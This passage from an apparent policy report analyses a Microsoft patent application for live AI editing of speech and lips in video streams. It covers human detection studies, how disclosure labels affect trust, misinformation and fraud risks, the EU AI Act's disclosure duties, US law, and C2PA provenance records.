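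Microsoft's edits would be both short and lip-synced, which should make them harder to detect than fakes with only one of these features. *AV-Deepfake1M* (2023), a collection of videos with short edits to sound and picture, comes closest to this combination. Its 25 test participants classified 65% of the videos correctly according to the paper's text, or 69% according to its table. They were much worse at finding the edit. A marked segment counted as correct only if its overlap with the real edit was at least half of the total time the two covered. Participants scored 1.92 out of 100 under this rule, and 15.32 when the required overlap was lowered to one tenth.

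In *PhonemeFake* (2025), Baser, Tanriverdi and colleagues edited audio in a way that resembles Microsoft's design. Software transcribed a recording and timed each word, a language model chose the most important word, and a speech generator helped to reverse, qualify or remove it. Detection accuracy among 78 people was up to 42% lower for these edits than for the wholly synthetic speech in older datasets. In *Detecting the Undetectable* (2025), 17 listeners noticed cut-and-paste edits more easily than edits in which AI filled a gap in the recording, the method VoiceCraft uses.

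Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, found that partial edits can be easier to notice than complete fakes. They asked 47 Americans to mark any part of a recording that sounded artificial. In partly synthetic recordings, the listeners marked 29.3% of the synthetic speech and 11.4% of the genuine speech around it. In wholly synthetic recordings, they marked only 8.3%. The speaker's real voice probably gave them something to compare the synthetic words with. Baser and colleagues' comparison had the opposite result, perhaps because the older fakes in it sounded robotic throughout.

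There is also evidence that people can be good at detecting altered clips. Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested 80 people in person for *What I See is What I Hear*, and the 31 with normal hearing judged 88% of clips correctly. Across all 80, participants spotted 81.5% of the clips with redrawn lips, far more than in Zong and colleagues' test. But these clips lasted 11 or 23 seconds, participants could replay them, and the fakery ran throughout. A viewer of a live speech would have perhaps half a second to notice a replaced word.

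Seventeen participants were deaf and did not use cochlear implants. They detected 41% of the fakes with altered sound and a genuine picture, while hearing people detected 90%. Lip-readers rely on mouth shapes to identify words, so a redrawn mouth that looks natural to most people might still show them the wrong word. The system's promised benefits for people with hearing loss would therefore need a separate test.

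Practice helps only a little. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 videos, told them the right answer after each one, and then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%, so people still got almost a third wrong after being told the answers. They also overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The videos came from an older dataset.

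### What fillers and stutters do for listeners

Fillers can make a speaker seem less knowledgeable. In an experiment published in 1995, the psychologists Susan Brennan and Maurice Williams played people recorded answers to general-knowledge questions. Listeners thought an answer was less likely to be right if it followed an "um" or "uh" than if it followed a silent pause. This supports the idea that removing fillers with software would benefit speakers, although a short quiz answer is very different from a lecture.

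The listeners in that experiment were using a real clue, since people tend to hesitate more when they are less sure of an answer. *The Use of Filled Pauses Across Multiple Discourse Contexts*, a study of children's speech, summarises research suggesting that "uh" tends to mark a short delay while the speaker looks for a word, whereas "um" tends to mark a longer delay and can be a sign to listeners that the speaker is uncertain or hasn't finished. Software that cut the "um" would remove that clue.

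Fillers can also help people recognise the next word. In *Why Um Helps Auditory Word Recognition*, Corley and Hartsuiker (2011) ran three experiments in which people looked at two pictures and followed recorded instructions to press the button for one of them. They responded faster when a delay came directly before the picture's name. The delay helped whether it contained an "um", silence or an artificial tone, so the benefit seems to come from the extra time.

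Replacing each "um" with an equally long silence should therefore preserve this benefit, while cutting the "um" and closing the gap would lose it. Silence, unlike cutting, also keeps the viewer's delay constant. The experiments measured how quickly people pressed a button, so they don't show whether an audience would understand or remember more of a talk.

Stuttering raises different questions because it is part of how some people speak. Listeners often assume that a person who stutters is nervous or less competent, so some speakers might be glad to have software hide it. But Stamma, a British charity for people who stammer, has campaigned for more stammering voices in the media. If viewers' devices removed the stutter, a broadcaster could put someone who stutters on air and the audience might never know.

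There appears to be no published survey of how people who stutter would feel about software removing the stutter from their speech. A charity's campaign can't show what most of them want, and one person might want different things in a job interview and a family video. Some speakers mention their stutter at the start of a talk to put the audience at ease. If the software removed every stutter but kept that remark, viewers would be confused.

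### How labels change trust

Most experiments on AI labels have used text or still images, so they can only suggest how people would respond to a label on edited live video. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes work by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels reduced trust in news headlines, including true ones. Readers had assumed that AI wrote the whole text. A general label such as "edited with AI" could make viewers doubt an entire speech even if the software had removed only one "um".

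A more specific label, such as "filler words removed", might prevent that misunderstanding, but more detail doesn't always increase trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews a study in which detailed notices about AI in news articles led readers to check sources more often but reduced their trust and their subscriptions. The readers had said they preferred detailed notices. More checking may be worth some loss of trust if the article or speech has been changed in an important way.

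Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled material. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment on images in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures. The labels also made them more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims whose pictures were labelled. If this applies to video, labelling honest edits could make an unlabelled fake more convincing. Pasternak and colleagues cite evidence that general warnings can make people more likely to call genuine clips fake without helping them identify fakes.

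In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, which *Unspectacular Feed* also reviews, people trusted someone less after learning that that person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. In Microsoft's design, the viewer's settings could trigger an edit without the speaker's knowledge. If a label didn't explain this, viewers might distrust the speaker because of the edit.

Labels meant to reassure viewers may have less effect than intended. Erscoi and Kinnunen added the message "This originates from a verified source" to a random half of their recordings. It had no reliable overall effect on how well people detected synthetic speech or how they rated its quality. But the participants' task was to look for fakes, and casual viewers might take the message more seriously.

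In three experiments by Wegmann and colleagues, none of which tested labels, people who thought a video had been altered tended to find it less credible. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to −0.40, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Suspicion may have lowered credibility, or people who already doubted the video may have been quicker to suspect it. In the third experiment, a synthetic face and voice together reduced the average credibility rating from 6.18 to 5.64 out of 7, but viewers learned as much as those who saw the original. This is mildly encouraging for translated lectures, though students may trust them a little less.

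### Misinformation and fraud

TechSpot points out that scammers already use live face swapping, and argues that changing what people say in a livestream could take misinformation and fraud to "new levels". The detection experiments support part of this argument. Many viewers would probably miss a well-made replacement of one word, especially if nobody told them to look for it. But people watching at home have some advantages over test participants, such as knowing the speaker's usual opinions, and might question a sentence that seemed out of character.

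The design's usefulness for fraud is less clear. Scammers who run their own streams can already say whatever they like behind a swapped face, so they have little need to edit their words. The technology would be more useful to someone who could interfere with a genuine broadcast, for example by changing the account number in a charity appeal. In Microsoft's design, that person would need to control the editing rules, the server or the viewer's device. Criminals could also build their own similar tool, whether or not Microsoft sells one.

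Misinformation is the more serious concern, because removing "not" can reverse a politician's position while leaving the rest of the speech genuine. Someone could record the altered version and post it online. Journalists could expose the change by comparing that version with the original, but only if they had a copy of the original and a reason to check.

Automatic detection isn't reliable enough to solve this. *A Training-Free Proactive Defense Against Partial Speech Manipulation via Self-Embedding Steganography* (2026) tested existing detectors on recordings with one swapped word. Their equal error rates, where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings falsely flagged, were between 44% and about 50%. Guessing would give 50%. Baser and colleagues built a detector for short edits that reduced the rate to between 9% and 12%.

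Even a detector with a 10% error rate would cause trouble on a large platform. If one sentence in every 1,000 contained a malicious edit, the detector would have a 90% chance of catching it. It would also flag about 100 of the 999 genuine sentences, so more than 99% of its warnings would be false.

Public knowledge of the technology could also help people deny things they really said. A politician caught making an embarrassing remark could claim that software had changed it. In Wegmann and colleagues' experiments, 10% to 14% of viewers of the unaltered video thought it had been altered, and around 40% were unsure. Some people might therefore accept such an excuse.

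None of these experiments measured whether a one-word edit in a live speech changes what people believe, how they vote or whether they send money to a scammer. The evidence that viewers would miss such edits is much stronger than the evidence about the harm they would cause.

### What a direct test would measure

No published study appears to have tested Microsoft's system, or any live system that replaces single words and redraws the lips. A test could randomly assign people to watch different versions of the same talk: the original, one with filler words removed, one with an important word replaced, and one with a factual error corrected. It could also vary whether the lips are redrawn to match the new audio and whether a label discloses the edits.

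The researchers shouldn't mention editing before the talk. Afterwards, they could first ask whether anything seemed odd, and only then whether the video had been edited and where. They should also ask what the speaker said, whether it was true and how competent the speaker seemed. Showing everyone an unaltered video after that would reveal whether the label had damaged trust in genuine footage. The speakers should also watch the edited versions and say whether the edits changed their meaning.

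Such a test would need many participants. If 10% of viewers suspected the original and 15% suspected the edited version, researchers would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Wegmann and colleagues had about 90 per group in the experiment with delayed sound.

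## What the filing and the law say about telling viewers and keeping the original

Viewers probably wouldn't notice a well-made edit, so they would need either a notice that the words had changed or access to the original. Published accounts of Microsoft's application describe storing the original but do not mention a notice.

### The "ground truth" recording

Patentlyze reports that only one dependent claim includes keeping the original recording, as "ground truth". TechSpot links the stored copy to translation and writes that the word-replacement claim does not include one. Both accounts would be right if the dependent claim builds on the translation claim. This is the most likely reading, but neither outlet gives the dependent claim's number. The claim's opening words would show whether this reading is correct, because a dependent claim names the claim it builds on (for example, "The method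 of claim 12, wherein ...").

Other outlets present the stored original as a general safeguard. *Microsoft patent proposes AI tool to rewrite speech in live broadcasts* says Microsoft wants to keep an official record to deal with misuse and confusion, and 环球网 describes an archive meant to counter tampering. They may be drawing on the application's description, where Microsoft could offer storage as an option for every version of the system. But the abstract and summary that Justia reproduces don't mention a stored original, so Microsoft doesn't present it as central to the invention.

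Microsoft's reason for keeping the copy is also uncertain. In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the reference data developers use to check a system's output. So Microsoft could want the original to check translations or improve the software, rather than to help the public find out what someone said.

A safeguard that appears only in a dependent claim is optional. If the patent office granted the claims as filed, the broader claim would cover the software whether it keeps the original or deletes it. Microsoft could also sell a product that doesn't keep the original.

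If Microsoft narrowed the translation claim to require a stored copy of the original video, a competitor could avoid that claim by deleting the original. But the examiner appears to have rejected the dependent claim on the stored copy along with the other claims, so this change alone might not be enough to win a grant.

### Who could check the copy

The published accounts don't specify who would keep the copy, for how long, or who could ask to see it. A high-definition stream of 5 megabits per second uses 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so a phone could store a few speeches. Its owner could delete them at any time, though. If a company kept the copy on a server, that company would decide who got access.

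A broadcaster normally has its own recording of a televised speech, so keeping another copy of the original adds little. A copy would matter more when nobody else is recording, such as when someone wears augmented-reality glasses in a small meeting. But keeping the original would mean recording everyone in the room. California requires the consent of all parties to record a confidential conversation, which could include a private meeting, though probably not a public lecture.

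A stored original shows what the speaker said but not what a particular viewer heard. To investigate a misleading edit, a journalist would also need the edited version or a log of the changes. An hour-long talk with 12 edits a minute would produce 720 log entries. At 100 bytes each, they would take up 72 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with the video. Viewers could also use the log to select a changed word and hear the original. The log would need protection, however, because an entry showing that the software removed "oh my God" might reveal something about the viewer's religion.

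环球网 also relays the worry that an edited stream could cause confusion once it spreads, even if the original still exists.

### Whether viewers would know about an edit

TechSpot points out that the word-replacement claim leaves open whether users would learn which edits the software made, or why. People who set up their own profiles would know the software was editing, but not which words it had changed. If they had asked for factual corrections, they couldn't tell which figures in a lecture came from the lecturer. A child whose parents chose the settings might not know about the editing at all.

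*Microsoft To Censor on the Fly* (Barney, 2008) reported that free-speech advocates raised the same problem with Microsoft's earlier patent on automatic censoring. They objected less to the censorship than to the risk that listeners would mistake the replacement words for the real ones.

The lack of any reported notice to viewers doesn't show that Microsoft would hide its edits, because patent applicants concentrate on what is new and on-screen labels already exist. But a claim that doesn't include a notice creates no duty to provide one, so the duty would have to come from the law or Microsoft's own policies.

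### How Article 50 would treat three edits

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets disclosure rules for AI systems that companies sell or people use, so filing a patent application does not trigger them. The provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, must mark synthetic sound and video so that software can detect it. The deployer, a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, must tell people when content is a deepfake.

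The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The definition doesn't require bad intent.

The provider does not have to mark the output where the system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The deployer's duty to disclose deepfakes has no such exception. An edit could therefore, in principle, be too minor to need a machine-readable mark but still require the deployer to disclose it if it misleads people.

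| Edit | Machine-readable mark from the provider | Notice from the deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Um" replaced by silence and a closed mouth | Probably not required | Probably not required |
| German sentence translated into English, with a copied voice and redrawn lips | Probably required | Probably required |
| "1936" changed to "1937" in the speaker's voice | Required | Required |

Removing an "um" usually counts as standard editing and leaves the meaning unchanged. The exception is harder to apply when the hesitation is part of an answer, so an editor can't rely on it just because the deleted sound was short.

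A faithful translation keeps the meaning but replaces nearly all the speech, which is a substantial change to the input. Viewers who asked for English would know software had produced it. But the definition of a deepfake refers to "a person", and someone who came into the room later could easily believe the speaker was speaking English.

Changing the year is the clearest case because it alters what the speaker claimed, even though it replaces only "six" with "seven". The Act has no exception for accurate corrections.

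Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the European Commission has published guidelines on these duties, alongside a voluntary code of practice on marking. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* quotes a complaint from the European Advertising Standards Alliance, a self-regulatory body, that the guidelines extend "deep fake" beyond the wording of the Act. Under that broader reading, the deployer's duty could cover some filler removal. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

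Deployers must still disclose the manipulation in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the performance. This lighter duty could apply to some of the films and concerts that Mark lists among the uses in Microsoft's application, but not to an ordinary lecture.

The notice must be clear and must reach people no later than when they first see or hear the content. An announcement at the start of a livestream would miss anyone who joined later, so a label that stays on the screen would be safer.

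### The dates now in force

Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says that an amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July and that its most important change was postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the substance of the transparency duties stayed the same.

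The amendment delayed one relevant duty. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, generative systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. That period has ended, and it never applied to deepfake notices. A system that Microsoft launched today would need to comply from its first day.

Massa, Grech and Scicluna note that the provisions on supervision and enforcement also took effect on 2 August. A large company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Microsoft's revenue was about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year, so its maximum fine would be about $8.5 billion. A regulator would have to consider how serious the breach was, so the fine for a missing label on one lecture would be far smaller.

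### When the viewer's own device makes the edit

If a broadcaster edits its stream on a server, it is the deployer and must give viewers any required deepfake notice. A streaming platform that offered personal filters would probably be a deployer too, because it would be running the software as part of its business, though it might argue that each viewer was the real user.

A viewer who edits a stream on a phone at home is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional activity. Nobody would have to provide a deepfake notice unless a court treated Microsoft as the deployer. As the provider, Microsoft would still have to mark the output, but the mark is for software to read, and a viewer would not see it unless the player displayed it.

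This gap matters less to the person who switched the editing on than to a friend watching the same screen or a child whose parents set up the profile. Parents would be acting personally, but a school using the same settings in class would be acting professionally and would probably have to notify its pupils. Similarly, someone who makes an altered clip and sends it to a few friends may fall outside the deployer's duty, but a reporter who makes one for work would not.

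### US rules on a speaker's words and likeness

The United States has no general federal law requiring a notice on altered video. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images, including AI-generated ones, so it would not apply to an edited lecture. Speakers would have to rely mainly on older law and state statutes.

The Supreme Court considered altered quotations in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued for defamation over a magazine profile that attributed to him words he denied saying. The court held that changing a speaker's words can support a claim only if it materially changes their meaning, "including any meaning conveyed by the manner or fact of expression". Cutting an ordinary "um" would almost never change the meaning that much, but deleting "not" often would.

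Defamation law, however, protects reputation rather than the accuracy of the record. If the software corrected a candidate's wrong unemployment figure, the candidate would probably suffer no harm, and the misled voters couldn't sue for defamation. A public figure harmed by a bad edit would also have to show that whoever was responsible knew the edit was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is hard when software chose the word.

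Many states give people some control over commercial uses of their name, voice or likeness. California's statute exempts uses connected with news, public affairs and sports broadcasts, which include many of the events Microsoft's system could edit. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers simulated voices as well as real ones. It can also make a company liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. Microsoft could argue that its software's main purpose is to translate or clean up speech.

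The NO FAKES Act would create a national right over realistic digital replicas. It would cover altered versions of real performances only if the alteration materially changes their "fundamental character". Removing a filler word probably wouldn't qualify, and it is unclear whether changing one fact in an hour-long speech would. Members of Congress reintroduced the bill in April 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

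The Family Movie Act, a copyright law from 2005, covers technology close to Microsoft's design. It lets members of a household skip or mute limited parts of a film at home, and lets companies supply the technology, provided that nobody makes a permanent copy of the altered version. The exemption does not cover replacing the original sound or pictures with new ones, so muting "damn" could qualify, but changing it to "darn" and redrawing the lips would not. A separate trademark provision in the same law protects makers of such filters if they show a clear notice at the start that the film has been altered. These protections apply only to motion pictures.

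State disclosure laws may matter more to a future product. The California AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio those systems create or alter. The companies must also give users the option of adding a visible label. Legislators moved the law's start date to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. More than two dozen states also have laws on election deepfakes, but some are vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election content.

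### The speaker's interest in consent

These laws deal mostly with money, reputation and deception, but speakers may object to an edit for other reasons. A comedian chooses particular words for their rhythm, and someone from Alabama may want the audience to hear "y'all". Either could reasonably complain even if the edit didn't make them look bad.

Requiring consent for every edit would also force a student who can't follow the lecturer's language to wait for permission to use a translation. Getting consent from audience members before they ask questions would be impractical. Viewers already adjust the volume and turn on captions without asking anyone.

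The stream could carry the speaker's choices. A lecturer might allow noise removal and translation, refuse changes to facts, and let viewers decide whether to remove filler words. Software could read those permissions before the talk began. This would work for planned events but not for bystanders in a live news report, where the safest default would be to leave their words unchanged.

### How a signed record would register an edit

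Microsoft and five other organisations founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021. It maintains a technical standard for recording where media came from and how people changed it. The record includes a hash, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if the file changes. A digital signature identifies who made the record and shows whether anyone has altered it since.

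Live video reaches viewers in short segments, and recent versions of the standard include methods for signing them during a broadcast. For the tour guide's "y'all", the process could work like this:

1. The broadcaster signs each segment as it leaves the studio.
2. Microsoft's system changes "y'all" to "everyone", so the broadcaster's signature no longer matches the segment containing the word.
3. The system creates a new record that names the broadcaster's version as its source and states that generative AI changed the sound and picture.
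4. The system signs the new record, and the viewer's player checks it and displays the history.

A two-second segment at 30 frames a second has 60 frames. An edit to 25 frames would affect one segment, or two if it crossed a boundary. But the edit also makes the video longer. If the system then divided or compressed the rest of the stream differently, it would also have to re-sign every later segment.

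Many cameras don't create this record, and websites often remove it when they compress a video. A screen recording produces a new file without the old history. Even when the record survives, viewers learn nothing from it unless their player shows it.

A phone or AR glasses that edit the video themselves could send the altered picture straight to the display without saving a file, leaving nothing to attach a record to. A hidden watermark in the sound and picture could survive a screen recording and point to a record stored elsewhere, but watermarks can fail, especially after heavy compression or a deliberate attempt to remove them.

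Signed records are most useful for confirming an original. If the broadcaster had signed the "ground truth" copy, a journalist could show that nobody had changed it since. Without a signature, people could dispute the copy's history. But a valid signature doesn't prove that a statement is true or that the signer disclosed every edit. A dishonest editor could also leave the record out, and a missing record wouldn't prove fakery because so much genuine video has none.

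### What Microsoft has promised elsewhere

Microsoft was working on signed records years before it filed this application. Business of Tech's *Microsoft launches two products around deep fakes* (2020) describes a tool in Azure, its cloud service, for adding hashes and certificates to media, and reader software to check them. Microsoft also introduced a detector that gave a confidence score for whether someone had manipulated a photo or video.

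In February 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised a "robust and comprehensive approach" to deepfakes, as quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft President*. The approach had six areas of focus, including lasting provenance records and watermarks. That July, Microsoft asked Congress to require AI providers to label synthetic content using the best available provenance tools. Callaghan and Kumar's application followed nine months later.

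ConductAtlas' *Synthetic Media and Deepfake Policy Commitment*, a third-party record of Microsoft's policies, lists participation in a voluntary framework from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. The framework calls for organisations to disclose synthetic media and for creators to explain how they obtained the informed consent of the people shown. Much of Microsoft's own language concerns "abusive" content, and few people would call removing an "um" abusive. Changing a fact in a politician's speech is much closer to the kind of deception Smith described.

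The published accounts of the application don't mention a signed record. The stored original partly meets Microsoft's commitments, but it doesn't show viewers that the video has been edited. Microsoft could add a label without changing the design, since a video with smooth joins can still carry a small "edited" sign.

Consent would be harder to add. Microsoft already requires customers who build a custom voice in Azure to provide a recorded statement of permission from the speaker. A lecturer could record one before a talk, but a passer-by interviewed on a livestream could not. To follow the same rule, the system would have to leave the passer-by's words unchanged or use a voice that was obviously not theirs.
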